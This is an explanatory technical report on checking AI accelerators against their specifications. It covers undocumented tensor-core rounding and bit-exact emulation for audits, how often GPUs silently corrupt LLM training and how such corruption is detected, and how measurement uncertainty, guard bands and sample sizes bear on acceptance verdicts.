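They also corrected earlier papers. Fang and colleagues had reported three extra accumulator bits on the MI100, but the sum is exact. Xie and colleagues wrote that the MI300X rounds a shifted sum of products at the 31st fraction bit. The chip rounds at the 32nd, then rounds down again before the final step. The software Xie and colleagues published does this correctly, so only their text was wrong. A buyer checking a chip against published arithmetic should therefore use the tested program rather than the paper's description.

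### Reproducing a GPU's results on an ordinary processor

Badash and colleagues built such a program, Hawkeye, for auditing. A customer who rents computing power cannot see whether the provider ran the promised model or a cheaper one. If an auditor repeats the calculation on another machine and gets slightly different numbers, the cause may be fraud or rounding. A program that imitates the GPU exactly lets the auditor rule out rounding.

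Hawkeye covers three NVIDIA generations (Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper) and the formats FP16, BF16 and FP8. It matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The FP8 match may not hold for all of an H100's circuits, because the tests used the type of instruction that, according to Khattak and Mikaitis, sends 8-bit inputs through the 16-bit circuits.

The method is slow. An Apple M4 Pro processor took 40.6 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the H100's FP8 arithmetic, roughly 600,000 times as long as the approximately 70 microseconds an H100 would need at peak speed. An auditor can therefore check samples but not a whole training run, and must know which GPU did the work. Badash and colleagues have not yet built Hawkeye into a complete model, and steps such as attention need further analysis because their results depend on how the software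 orders the operations.

One example from Badash and colleagues contradicts the models. They take the dot product of (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) and (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and report 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, but they also found that these two chips have the same FP16 arithmetic. With 24 fraction bits, the last bit next to 65,504 is worth about 0.00195, so both chips should drop the two products of 0.001 and return 0. An H100 has 25 fraction bits, so the last bit is worth about 0.00098, each product is truncated to that value, and the total rounds to 0.0020. The chip reported as an A100 was therefore probably an H100, unless the two runs used different software.

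This kind of arithmetic can also help verify a chip's identity. If a card sold as an H100 returns 0 for this sum when using a single matrix instruction, it is probably an older model with altered firmware. The test cannot distinguish an A100 from an L40S in FP16.

### Whether undocumented arithmetic can fail to conform

A chip cannot violate a rounding rule that nobody has stated. NVIDIA's 2020 documentation, quoted in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi, Higham and colleagues, 2021), explicitly leaves the order of accumulation, the rounding and the handling of subnormal inputs unspecified. A buyer who knew this text has no claim on the grounds that an H100 keeps only 13 bits.

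A buyer of an H100 has a claim if the contract promises FP32 accumulation for 8-bit inputs, because the chip's native instruction does not deliver it. The instruction's output is in FP32 format, but the chip truncates the number after the 13th fraction bit, so the last ten of the 23 fraction bits are always zero. A seller who writes only "FP32 output" has described the storage format correctly, and the parties would have to argue over what a reasonable buyer understood by it.

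Xie and colleagues advise developers who need more precision on Hopper chips to process 8-bit matrices with 16-bit instructions, which halves the peak speed. An H100 therefore cannot offer its declared FP8 speed and a wide accumulator at the same time, and a table of speeds does not show this.

There are good reasons to publish how a device does its arithmetic. Without that information, developers cannot easily trace a faulty training run to the accumulator, and competitors have no specification to follow if they want to build a chip that gives the same results. Mathematicians need the rounding rules to calculate how large an error can become, and auditors need them to repeat a calculation exactly.

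None of these studies quotes a maker's explanation for leaving the arithmetic unspecified, so the reasons are harder to establish. Saving chip area and power explains why the arithmetic deviates from IEEE 754, but not why makers keep the accumulator's width secret. According to a blog post by PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine learning library, the adders in a matrix unit need many more bits than the multipliers, so the accumulator's width strongly affects the chip's area and power. The MI300X may round down for a similar reason. In the usual binary code for negative numbers, cutting off the last bits rounds down, so this kind of rounding needs no extra circuit.

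A more likely reason for the silence is that makers want to be free to change the design. Over three generations, NVIDIA went from adding products in groups of 4 to groups of 8 and then 16, and each step changed some results. It could not have made these changes if it had promised the V100's arithmetic to all future customers. A maker could avoid the problem by publishing the rules for each chip without promising to keep them for the next one. Secrecy is probably worth little now that outsiders have worked out the rules for most data-centre GPUs and released them as free software.

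That software is still no substitute for a declaration, because it describes the chips that the researchers tested and the maker has not agreed to be bound by it. A buyer who depends on the arithmetic can specify in the contract the variant of each format, the instruction or library routine, the treatment of subnormals and a minimum accumulator width, for which Xie and colleagues recommend at least 23 fraction bits. The buyer can also name a version of a reference program and a set of inputs, and require identical output. Comparing outputs bit by bit avoids the arguments over the last few percent that can arise with measured speeds.

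## Silent errors: devices that return wrong results without warning

Buyers assume that an accelerator calculates correctly, and datasheets rarely state how often it may make errors. A chip that lists FP32 among its formats but always returns 0 for 2 × 3 clearly does not support FP32. If it makes that error only once in six weeks, it is harder to say whether the chip meets its specification, because the maker has not stated a permitted error rate.

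A faulty chip can return different results from fault-free chips of the same model running the same instruction. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip may detect a fault and correct it or stop the program. In other cases the program continues with a wrong number and nobody gets a warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Undocumented rounding does not cause these errors, because all fault-free chips of one model round the same way.

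### How a chip comes to calculate wrongly

Makers test their chips before selling them, but rarely for more than a few minutes each, and some defective chips pass. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a defect can act. A wire can be stuck at 0 or 1 regardless of its input, or a weak transistor or connection can slow a signal down. A signal has to cross a block of logic and reach a register before the next clock tick, and if it arrives late, the register can store the wrong bit. A lower voltage slows the transistors and a faster clock leaves less time, so a circuit that barely meets its timing can work at one setting and fail at another.

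Wear also slows circuits, and a path with little time to spare can start to fail after months of use. It is less clear how much of the problem wear causes. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that of the faulty chips Google sent from its data centres back to vendors for analysis, 29% failed tests they had passed when new. The paper does not attribute these failures to end-of-life ageing, because they usually come long before it. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures to ageing. It examines 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters, where 40% of the faults appeared about a year after installation. The two papers may describe the same thing, since a year is early in a chip's life and a weak spot left by manufacturing may take a year of heavy use to fail.

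Data-centre accelerators protect their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC). When the chip stores a number, it also stores a few check bits calculated from that number, which it checks when it reads the number back. The usual codes correct one flipped bit and detect two. But they protect a number only while it is in storage. If a multiplier returns 7 for 2 × 3, the chip stores 7 with the correct check bits for 7, and the later check passes. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between a GPU's ECC error count and its silent errors, and the faulty GPUs also had normal clock speeds and temperatures.

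### How often it happens

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption. The run, which Meta described in 2024, used up to 16,000 H100 GPUs, and these six made up 1.4% of its unexpected interruptions. Google estimated in 2023 that a silent corruption event affected the training of its Gemini models every one to two weeks.

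*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours by checking calculations while training jobs were running. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Llama 3's six interruptions work out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but Meta counted only errors that stopped the job. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure. If the same share applied to Llama 3, about 30 more errors would have gone unnoticed, though the hardware and software differ.

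Other sources report the rate of faulty chips instead of incidents. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres silently corrupt data. Their estimates range from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms and show no clear improvement over four generations. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, whereas bit flips from cosmic rays and similar causes used to occur at a rate of one per million.

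Google also measured how often faulty chips err by adding checks to thousands of training jobs on machine learning accelerators known to be defective. The median chip returned 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 1,090 hours (about six weeks). At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips with ten faulty ones would have an error every four or five days. This estimate is rough because it uses a median and some chips are far worse, but it is within a factor of two of ByteDance's result.

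### What the wrong numbers look like

Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, simulated a cut-down data-centre GPU gate by gate. In each run they fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 and ran one of 63 small test programs. The work took more than three million simulator-hours. About 25,000 runs produced wrong results without warning, and 28,000 ended in a detected error or a hang.

The silent runs produced about 600 million wrong values. Of these, 50.7% were zero, 48.3% were other finite numbers, and only 1.0% were infinity or NaN. Training software commonly checks for infinity and NaN, but that check would miss nearly all of these errors. The share of zeros may be lower in practice, because the simulated memory started out full of zeros, which remained wherever a fault kept the program from writing its result. In a real training job, that memory would often hold numbers left over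 from earlier work.

Fewer than 40% of the ordinary wrong numbers had exactly one flipped bit. Many earlier studies simulated faults by flipping one random bit, so their results may not apply to real GPUs.

Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct value was −8.58 × 10^20, but in rare cases the GPU returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

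### Which errors fade during training

Most isolated errors fade because later training steps use correct data. Errors tend to do lasting harm if they recur often, produce very large gradients, or change which words the model attends to.

In the forward pass of each training step, the model makes predictions and the program calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. In the backward pass, the program calculates gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The optimizer then changes the weights.

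Ma and colleagues studied silent errors in 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. They fixed the order of all calculations, so any difference within a pair had to come from a fault. In the first experiment, 12 of the 15 faulty machines produced errors. The worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in the forward pass of attention, while several others got fewer than one in 100 million wrong.

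In another experiment, Ma and colleagues copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step. The error in the gradients was then at most 5.1% of their size. Without this correction, the loss stayed close to normal but the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine. Two healthy runs with different random starting values also end with different weights, so drift alone does not prove harm. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further, gave clearer evidence. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as good as those from healthy machines, but on some the loss jumped suddenly, and in a few cases this ruined the model.

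Simulating faults gives researchers more control. Tyagi and colleagues took more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output from a simulation of the H100's circuits and replayed them while training GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They completed 7,664 runs, each with one faulty GPU among 16. Depending on the number format, 57 to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value. Errors in up to 1% of the training steps did not measurably change perplexity.

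In some of the other runs, the loss rose and stayed high, with or without sudden jumps. Some of the damage also did not show up in perplexity. Models whose loss had jumped and recovered, or had looked normal throughout, still scored lower than fault-free models on two language tests.

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, but that holds only for the runs that finished. For the smaller model, 41.9% of FP8 runs crashed, compared with 26.9% in BF16 and 16.7% in FP16. Only 0.5% of FP8 runs finished with a changed perplexity, compared with 11% in FP16. An operator might still prefer FP8 because a crash is at least visible.

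Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix instructions on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. In the forward pass the damage was mostly brief, but in the backward pass it could last. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, so one huge gradient distorts many later updates. Altenbernd and colleagues then injected backward-pass faults about once every 100 steps for 10,000 steps:

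| Model size | Final loss without faults | Final loss with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 |

The fault-free models had reached the higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault cost about 30 to 40 steps of progress.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that some forward-pass errors also persist. Attention compares a "query" from each word with "keys" from the others to set how much weight each gets, then combines their "values" using those weights. The study corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the steps while training two small models. Errors in the values, and in the layers that process each word separately, caused large jumps in the loss that faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end, because the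 model had given weight to the wrong words and learned from the result.

The studies differ on how much harm errors in the backward pass cause. Xia and colleagues found similar damage from errors in most gradients, but Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the weight gradients did little harm. Tyagi and colleagues averaged the weight gradients across 16 GPUs, which reduced one GPU's error to a sixteenth. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, so there was no averaging to reduce the error. Averaging does not help against an infinite gradient, which can spoil the step for every GPU.

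These simulated error rates are all high. At ten seconds per step, Google's median faulty chip would make an error about once in 390,000 steps, which would probably leave no trace in the finished model. The danger comes from the worst chips. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the workloads that had exposed the faulty GPUs, some gave a wrong result every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Amazon's *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

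### Screening with known answers

The most direct test is to run a program whose correct result is known and compare the output with that result. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes running a large library of such tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines, after silent errors in ordinary processors damaged an application's data. Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention* describes tests of new GPUs that last from hours to several days and include screening for silent corruption.

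Screening misses many faulty chips. Zheng and colleagues found that the stress test GPU-Burn caught 20% of the GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed as faulty, and hardware diagnostic tools caught 30%. In Lei and colleagues' study, the vendor's diagnostics took hours and caught two of eight faulty machines, whereas earlier work at ByteDance had put the share caught at about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to their eight machines having already passed a strict screen before entering service. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well a screen works on newly delivered machines, but it does show that repeating the screen later adds little.

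Tests can miss silent errors partly because a fault may affect only some circuits and inputs. Zheng and colleagues tested four faulty GPUs in several number formats. On the general arithmetic units, three made errors in FP32 and the fourth only with 64-bit numbers. On the tensor cores, all four multiplied matrices correctly in BF16 and FP16, so they would all have passed a test that used only BF16 matrices. Other GPUs made errors only when the inputs fell within a certain range.

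Chance also matters. If a faulty chip makes an error in a fraction p of all test runs, the probability that it passes n runs is

(1 − p)^n.

If a chip produces an error once every 1,090 hours on average, a three-day test has about a 6% chance of catching one. A 95% chance would require about 136 days of testing. In one large group of Google's servers, a few days of testing before use found 12% of the machines that turned out to be defective.

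Finally, a chip can work correctly during the test and fail afterwards. Only a quarter of ByteDance's faults appeared in testing before deployment. Restarting a machine can also hide a fault. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU with a known memory fault that passed every offline test after a reboot and failed again a month later.

### Running a calculation twice

A program can also check a result without knowing the answer in advance, by repeating the calculation. Repeating every calculation doubles the amount of computation, and a second run on the same circuit misses any fault that gives the same wrong answer every time, such as a stuck wire.

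Lei and colleagues reduced the overhead of checking by using calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them in the backward pass. ByteDance's system, AEGIS, reduces the original and recalculated results to short fingerprints and compares them. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents. With its other checks included, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

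Another approach is to repeat a step only when something looks wrong. Altenbernd and colleagues watch for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates, which reduces speed by about 1%. Repeating the suspicious steps brought all three model sizes back to their fault-free loss. Xia and colleagues always repeat the query and key calculations, whose errors are hard to see later, and use checks that need less computation elsewhere. Their method slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another. In both studies, the researchers switched the simulated fault off for the repeated step, but on a permanently faulty chip the second attempt might be wrong too.

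### Comparing devices

Two chips are unlikely to have the same defect, so comparing their results exposes even errors that one chip repeats every time. If the two disagree, the operator knows only that one of them is wrong and needs a third chip to find out which.

When a training job behaves strangely, SDCHunter, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares fingerprints of the results. It then narrows the search to a single GPU. This method requires healthy chips to produce identical results, bit for bit. Since the order of additions affects rounding, the operator must fix that order across the whole cluster. Zheng and colleagues report that doing so changed ByteDance's training speed by less than 0.01%. SDCHunter had found 40 faulty GPUs by the time they submitted the paper.

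Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter's coverage of confirmed faulty GPUs was 100%. This figure may be too high, because a GPU that the system missed might never have been confirmed as faulty. With simulated faults, coverage was 91%. SDCHunter starts only after someone notices a problem, so it does not look for errors that leave the loss normal.

Adding measurements to a program can make a fault harder to detect. When Zheng and colleagues added many measurements to the programs running on two faulty GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the measurements changed the timing.

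### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum tests a matrix multiplication for much less than the cost of repeating it. Suppose a chip multiplies

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [51 62; 73 85],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is

C = [197 232; 445 526].

The sums of C's rows are 429 and 971. The program can also get these sums without C. It first adds up each row of B, which gives 113 and 158, and then multiplies A by this column:

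1 × 113 + 2 × 158 = 429
3 × 113 + 4 × 158 = 971.

If a fault changes 526 to 590, the second row of C adds up to 1,035 instead of 971, which shows that the row contains an error. A similar check on the columns would identify the exact entry. The row check adds little computation for large matrices. With 4,096 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 2,000 times as many operations as the check.

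Rounding can make the two results differ even on a healthy chip. BF16 has eight significant bits, so it can represent only every second whole number from 256 to 512 and every fourth from 512 to 1,024. A chip that stores C in BF16 rounds 445 to 444 and 526 to 528. The second row then adds up to 972, while the other calculation gives 971. Rounding can shift the first entry by up to 1 and the second by up to 2, so the program should allow a difference of up to 3.

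This tolerance lets small errors through. If a fault turns 528 into 524, the row adds up to 968, and the difference of 3 passes. A fault that turns 528 into 532 brings the sum to 976, and the difference of 5 raises an alarm.

Lei and colleagues avoid most of this problem by adding up the rows while the results are still in the tensor core's FP32 accumulator. In the example, the accumulator holds 445 and 526 exactly, so the tolerance can be close to zero. In their tests with simulated faults, checksums on BF16 results reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large. In service, they never located a real fault with BF16 checksums. However, summing in the accumulator doesn't check the final rounding to BF16 or the writing of the result to memory.

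A checksum also misses two errors in one row that cancel each other out. If A or B is already wrong when the multiplication starts, both calculations use the same wrong numbers and agree. The method is also hard to apply to steps other than matrix multiplication. One of the eight machines that Lei and colleagues examined made its errors in normalization, which rescales intermediate results, and the matrix checksum missed them. Altenbernd and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues also tried checksums on their faulty machines, mostly without success, which suggests that those faults lay outside the matrix units.

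### What an honest error rate would have to state

Errors are spread so unevenly across chips that a single average rate would be misleading. Multiplying Google's two figures gives about one wrong result per 1.1 million chip-hours, but hardly any chip has that rate. About 999 in 1,000 chips have no known fault, and the remaining one gives a wrong result every few weeks or much more often. A maker would therefore have to declare both the share of chips that may be faulty and how often a faulty chip may give a wrong result.

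The rate also depends on the program. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) deals with errors from particle strikes on healthy GPUs. Its researchers exposed GPUs to a neutron beam to measure how often each type of instruction failed, and then estimated a separate rate for every application. Manufacturing defects are even more sensitive to the program, so a declared rate needs a named workload, number format and set of inputs. It also needs the temperature, power and clock settings, the period of use it covers, and a definition of a wrong result. A declaration might read:

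"Over three years of use at the rated power and temperature, no more than 300 chips per million will produce output that differs in any bit from the reference output of the named BF16 training program. A faulty chip will produce a wrong output no more than once per 1,000 hours on average."

A maker that reports a rate of silent errors should also state how many chips it tested, for how long, and what share of their calculations it checked. Without these figures, a low rate may only reflect too little testing.

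The buyer and the vendor also have to agree on what counts as proof that a chip is faulty. Vendors could not reproduce any fault in 36% of the chips that Google returned for analysis. Google had probably returned some healthy chips by mistake, but Mitra and colleagues also note that vendors often cannot run a customer's full workload. A purchase contract could therefore require the vendor to replace a chip if its output on a saved workload repeatedly differs from that of two other chips of the same model, even if the chip passes the vendor's own tests.

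## From measurement to verdict: uncertainty, margins and sample size

Some checks have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether two outputs match bit for bit or whether a card has all its render units. Speed, bandwidth and power are harder to judge because repeated measurements differ slightly, so a reading just above the limit may come from a device whose true value is just below it. Buyers also rarely run long tests on every device, so they often have to judge a whole delivery from a sample.

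### What to settle before the test

The usual method for handling uncertain readings comes from *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). The text is better known as JCGM 106, after the joint committee of measurement and standards bodies that wrote it, and it also forms part of ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement*.

The method applies to a property with essentially one true value. "The speed of an H100" has no such value, so the parties have to specify exactly what is being measured, such as the average speed of a given multiplication from second 2 to second 60 of a run. They also have to fix the test conditions, including the chip's settings, the software, the input data and the temperature of the incoming air.

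A power limit is ambiguous unless it states the period over which power is averaged. *PACER* (Jain, Morris et al., 2026) measured the power of AMD's MI300X, which is rated at 750 watts, once per millisecond. While the chip ran language models, its power often rose above 750 watts. About 80% of these peaks stayed below 1.2 times the limit, but a few reached 1.7 times. An Open Compute Project specification allows short peaks of up to twice the rated power for 20 microseconds and 1.25 times for 10 milliseconds, as long as the average over a second stays within the rating. The same chip can therefore exceed 750 watts on a one-millisecond reading and meet the limit on a one-second average. If a contract says only "at most 750 watts", the verdict depends on which instrument the tester uses.

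The parties also need a limit and a decision rule for how to account for uncertainty in the verdict. OIML treats the choice of limit as a business or policy decision, because it depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict. Both sides should agree on the rule before the test, since afterwards each will prefer the rule that favours it.

### A reading of 504 against a limit of 500

Take an invented example. A contract requires at least 500 TFLOPS, and the tester measures 504 with a standard uncertainty of 5. The standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of the values that the true speed might plausibly have. Suppose these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around 504, the tester has corrected all known errors, and nobody knew much about the device's speed beforehand. The reading then lies

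z = (504 − 500) / 5 = 0.8

standard uncertainties above the limit. For a normal distribution, this gives a 79% chance that the device conforms and a 21% chance that it does not.

Laboratories often report an expanded uncertainty, which is usually twice the standard uncertainty. If the 5 in the example were an expanded uncertainty, z would be 1.6 and the chance of conformity about 95%. The buyer should therefore ask whether a report gives the standard or the expanded uncertainty.

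The 500 is a tolerance limit, which applies to the device's true speed, while an acceptance limit applies to the reading. Under the simplest rule the two limits are equal, so the device passes with a reading of 504. OIML also calls this rule "shared risk", because each side bears some of the risk of a wrong verdict. When a reading falls exactly on the limit, the verdict has a 50% chance of being wrong.

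A buyer who wants at least 95% confidence in every accepted device needs a higher acceptance limit:

500 + 1.645 × 5 ≈ 508.

The interval between 500 and 508 is a guard band, and the device that measured 504 fails because its result falls inside it. ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking products against specifications, uses a guard band of two standard uncertainties by default. That would put the acceptance limit at 510 and limit the chance that an accepted device is nonconforming to 2.3%.

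A guard band protects the buyer from devices that are too slow, but it also means that more of the seller's compliant devices fail the test. The next table shows how a device's chance of passing depends on its true speed.

| True speed, TFLOPS | Conforms? | Passes with a limit of 500 | Passes with a limit of 508.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 495 | no | 16% | 0.4% |
| 498 | no | 34% | 2% |
| 500 | yes, just | 50% | 5% |
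| 505 | yes | 84% | 26% |
| 510 | yes | 98% | 64% |
| 520 | yes | nearly 100% | 99% |

The probability of accepting a nonconforming device (a false acceptance) is the consumer's risk, and the probability of rejecting a conforming one (a false rejection) is the producer's risk. With the guard band, a device at 498 almost never passes, but a conforming device at 505 fails about three times out of four. Moving the acceptance limit lowers one risk and raises the other, while a more accurate measurement reduces both. With a standard uncertainty of 1, the acceptance limit would be 501.6, and the device at 505 would nearly always pass.

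If 500 TFLOPS were instead an upper limit set by a regulator, the reading of 504 would mean only a 21% chance that the chip conformed. To be 95% sure that a chip is within the limit, the regulator would need a reading of about 492 or less. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), written for British laboratories, has worked examples for both kinds of limit and an appendix on the problems with rules that ignore uncertainty.

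A regulator may instead want to prove a violation. OIML gives the example of a 100 km/h speed limit and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. The radar has to show at least 107 km/h for the police to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding. At 95% confidence, a regulator would need a reading of about 508 TFLOPS to prove that a chip exceeds 500 TFLOPS. Between 492 and 508, the test proves neither compliance nor violation. The rule then has to specify whether a reading in that range counts as a violation, and an exporter asking for permission and the licensing office would probably want different answers.

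Earlier measurements of other devices can also change the verdict. Suppose many devices of this model have been measured accurately, and their speeds follow a normal distribution with mean 520 and standard deviation 10. Combining this with the reading of 504, each weighted by the inverse square of its standard deviation, gives a best estimate of 507.2 with an uncertainty of 4.5. The chance of conformity rises from 79% to about 95%, although the tester has learned nothing new about this device. The calculation assumes that all devices belong to the same normal distribution. If a production fault has created a separate group of slow devices near 500, a reading of 504 may well come from that group, and the calculation would overstate the chance of conformity, so a contract is safer if it relies on the reading alone.

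### Spread between runs on one device

To estimate the standard uncertainty, the tester has to know how much readings vary and why. A simple way to start is to repeat the test on one device.

*Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) reports repeated tests of individual GPUs on supercomputers and other large clusters in the United States. Each run multiplied large matrices of 32-bit numbers 100 times, and the runs were repeated over days or weeks. The median spread between runs on a single GPU was 0.12% on one cluster of NVIDIA V100 GPUs and 0.44% on another, but 6.06% on a cluster of AMD MI60 GPUs.

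Language models can give less stable measurements because they alternate between heavy and light calculations within microseconds, while the MI300X adjusts its clock only about once a millisecond. Jain and colleagues explain that a clock speed chosen for a light step can be too high for the heavy step that follows. Power then overshoots and the chip slows down, so the same calculation may run at a different clock speed each time.

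Averaging reduces this kind of spread. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 TFLOPS, the average of 25 independent runs has a standard deviation of 1 TFLOPS. But if the room is too warm in all 25 runs, averaging won't remove the resulting error.

### Spread between devices of the same model

Sinha and colleagues collected more than 18,800 hours of data and tested over 90% of the GPUs in the clusters they studied. Excluding outliers, the gap in speed between the fastest and slowest GPUs of the same model averaged 8% of the median and reached 22% at most. The slowest outliers in matrix multiplication took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

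The spread depended on the program. It was 5 to 9% for matrix multiplication, depending on the cluster, and 22% for training the image model ResNet-50 on four GPUs at a time. Two programs that mostly waited for memory varied by only about 1%. A buyer who tests only memory-bound programs would miss most of the differences.

Manufacturing explains part of the spread. *ClusterBench* (2026) notes that small manufacturing differences change how fast each chip can run and how much current it leaks. A leakier chip reaches the power limit at a lower clock speed. Sinha and colleagues saw this on two V100s at the same temperature and nearly the same power. One ran at about 1,327 MHz and the other at 1,440 MHz, which made an 8% difference in speed. Water cooling narrowed the range of temperatures in a cluster but not the range of speeds.

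A device can be slow for reasons other than a bad chip. When two GPUs in a cluster cooled by mineral oil were unusually slow, the operators marked the pump that stirs the oil in that cabinet for inspection. The spread among devices also depends on the power setting. On 12 V100s, it was 9% at the full 300 watts and 18% at 150 watts.

Newer hardware shows the same effect, but the studies measure it differently.

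| Study | Devices | Spread between devices | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | V100, MI60 and Quadro RTX 5000 | 5–9% | matrix multiplication, without outliers |
| Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM* | more than 20,000 GPUs, from V100 to H200 | 1.64–14.04% | matrix multiplication, typical time on each GPU |
| Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM* | 128 NVIDIA L40s | 27.7% | language model, fastest against slowest |

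The 27.7% includes the two most extreme GPUs, which the 8% leaves out, and a range between extremes tends to grow as testers add devices, so the 27.7% does not show that variation has tripled since 2022. Wawdhane and colleagues found a difference of up to 7.7% in the eight GPUs of a single server over a week.

In the same study, the time per generated token varied by 1.44% between Amazon's Trainium chips and by 15.86% between L40s, with the MI300X in between. This is weak evidence that Trainium chips are more uniform, because each platform ran a different language model and Trainium handled 32 requests at once while the others handled 128. The differences between L40s grew with the number of requests.

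Golden and colleagues, most of them at Meta, report average clock speeds from about 945 to 1,980 MHz across 286,212 fully busy H100 GPUs. The GPUs were presumably running different jobs, so differences between the chips explain only part of that range. In a repeated matrix multiplication, the researchers traced 76% of clock changes to temperature limits set in software. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a power study of the H100 and H200, also found notable differences between GPUs but less than 5% variation within a single GPU.

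Differences in speed between devices tend to persist, so retesting a slow device will rarely make it pass. In one of the clusters Sinha and colleagues studied, eight of the ten slowest GPUs for matrix multiplication were also outliers for ResNet-50. Among the L40s in one server, the fastest and slowest stayed the same for every number of simultaneous requests.

These differences matter when a contract sets a minimum for measured speed. If speeds are normally distributed, a spread of 8% by Sinha and colleagues' definition corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5%. With a median of 520 TFLOPS, about 0.5% of devices would fall below 500 TFLOPS even though none is defective. A maker has to set the guaranteed minimum well below the speed of a typical device, or expect returns. Some operators, such as Microsoft in its Azure cloud, derive their limits from measurements of their own machines.

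### Spread between software versions

A new driver or library can change the speed of every device at once. Jain and colleagues changed the power management of production MI300X GPUs, partly by capping the clock speed in firmware, and gained 3 to 12% without changing the programs. That gain is as large as the usual spread between chips, so a device that fails a test could pass it after an update.

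Testing more devices does not average out the effect of a software update, because they all run the same software. The tester can keep a few reference devices and measure them again after each update. If they all become 4% faster, the update is the likely cause, and a new device that gains only 4% has not improved relative to the others.

The source of the spread determines what a tester should repeat. To estimate the average speed of a model from d devices with r runs on each, the squared standard uncertainty is

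u² = (spread between devices)² / d + (spread between runs)² / (d × r).

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5% between devices and 1% between runs. One hundred runs on a single device leave an uncertainty of 1.5% about the accelerator model's average. Splitting the same 100 runs across 20 devices, with five on each, reduces it to 0.35%. For a verdict on one device, only the runs on that device count.

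### How many devices to test

A good average does not show that every device conforms. For that, the buyer has to ask how many devices in the delivery might fail. If a share p of a large delivery is defective, a random sample of n devices contains at least one defective device with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 0.5% of devices are defective, the upper bound NVIDIA gave for the missing render units, a sample of 20 has only about a 10% chance of including a defective device. For a 95% chance, the buyer needs a sample of 598. If a sample of 20 contains no defective devices, it rules out only defect rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

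The formula assumes that the test catches every defective device in the sample. With GPU-Burn, the stress test that caught 20% of ByteDance's silently faulty GPUs, the sample would have to be about 3,000 to give the same chance of finding a defective device.

In a small delivery, each device is a noticeable share of the total, so the buyer needs fewer tests but must test a larger fraction of the batch. At a defect rate of 0.5%, a batch of 1,000 contains five defective devices, and a sample of 450 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A batch of 200 contains only one defective device, and the same chance requires 190 tests, so the buyer might as well test every device. A batch of 50 cannot have a defect rate of 0.5%, because a single defective device is already 2%. Buyers can usually run quick checks, such as a readout of the installed units, on every device and sample only for tests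 that take days.

Defects also tend to cluster, because one faulty production step can affect a whole lot. Suppose a delivery of 10,000 devices comes from 20 lots of 500, and all 50 defective devices are in one lot. A random sample from the whole delivery works as well as before. But if the buyer tests all 500 devices from a single lot, the chance of finding the problem is only 5%, because 19 of the 20 lots are clean. Testing 30 devices from every lot takes 600 tests and finds at least one defective device about 96% of the time. When one turns up, the buyer should test the rest of that lot.

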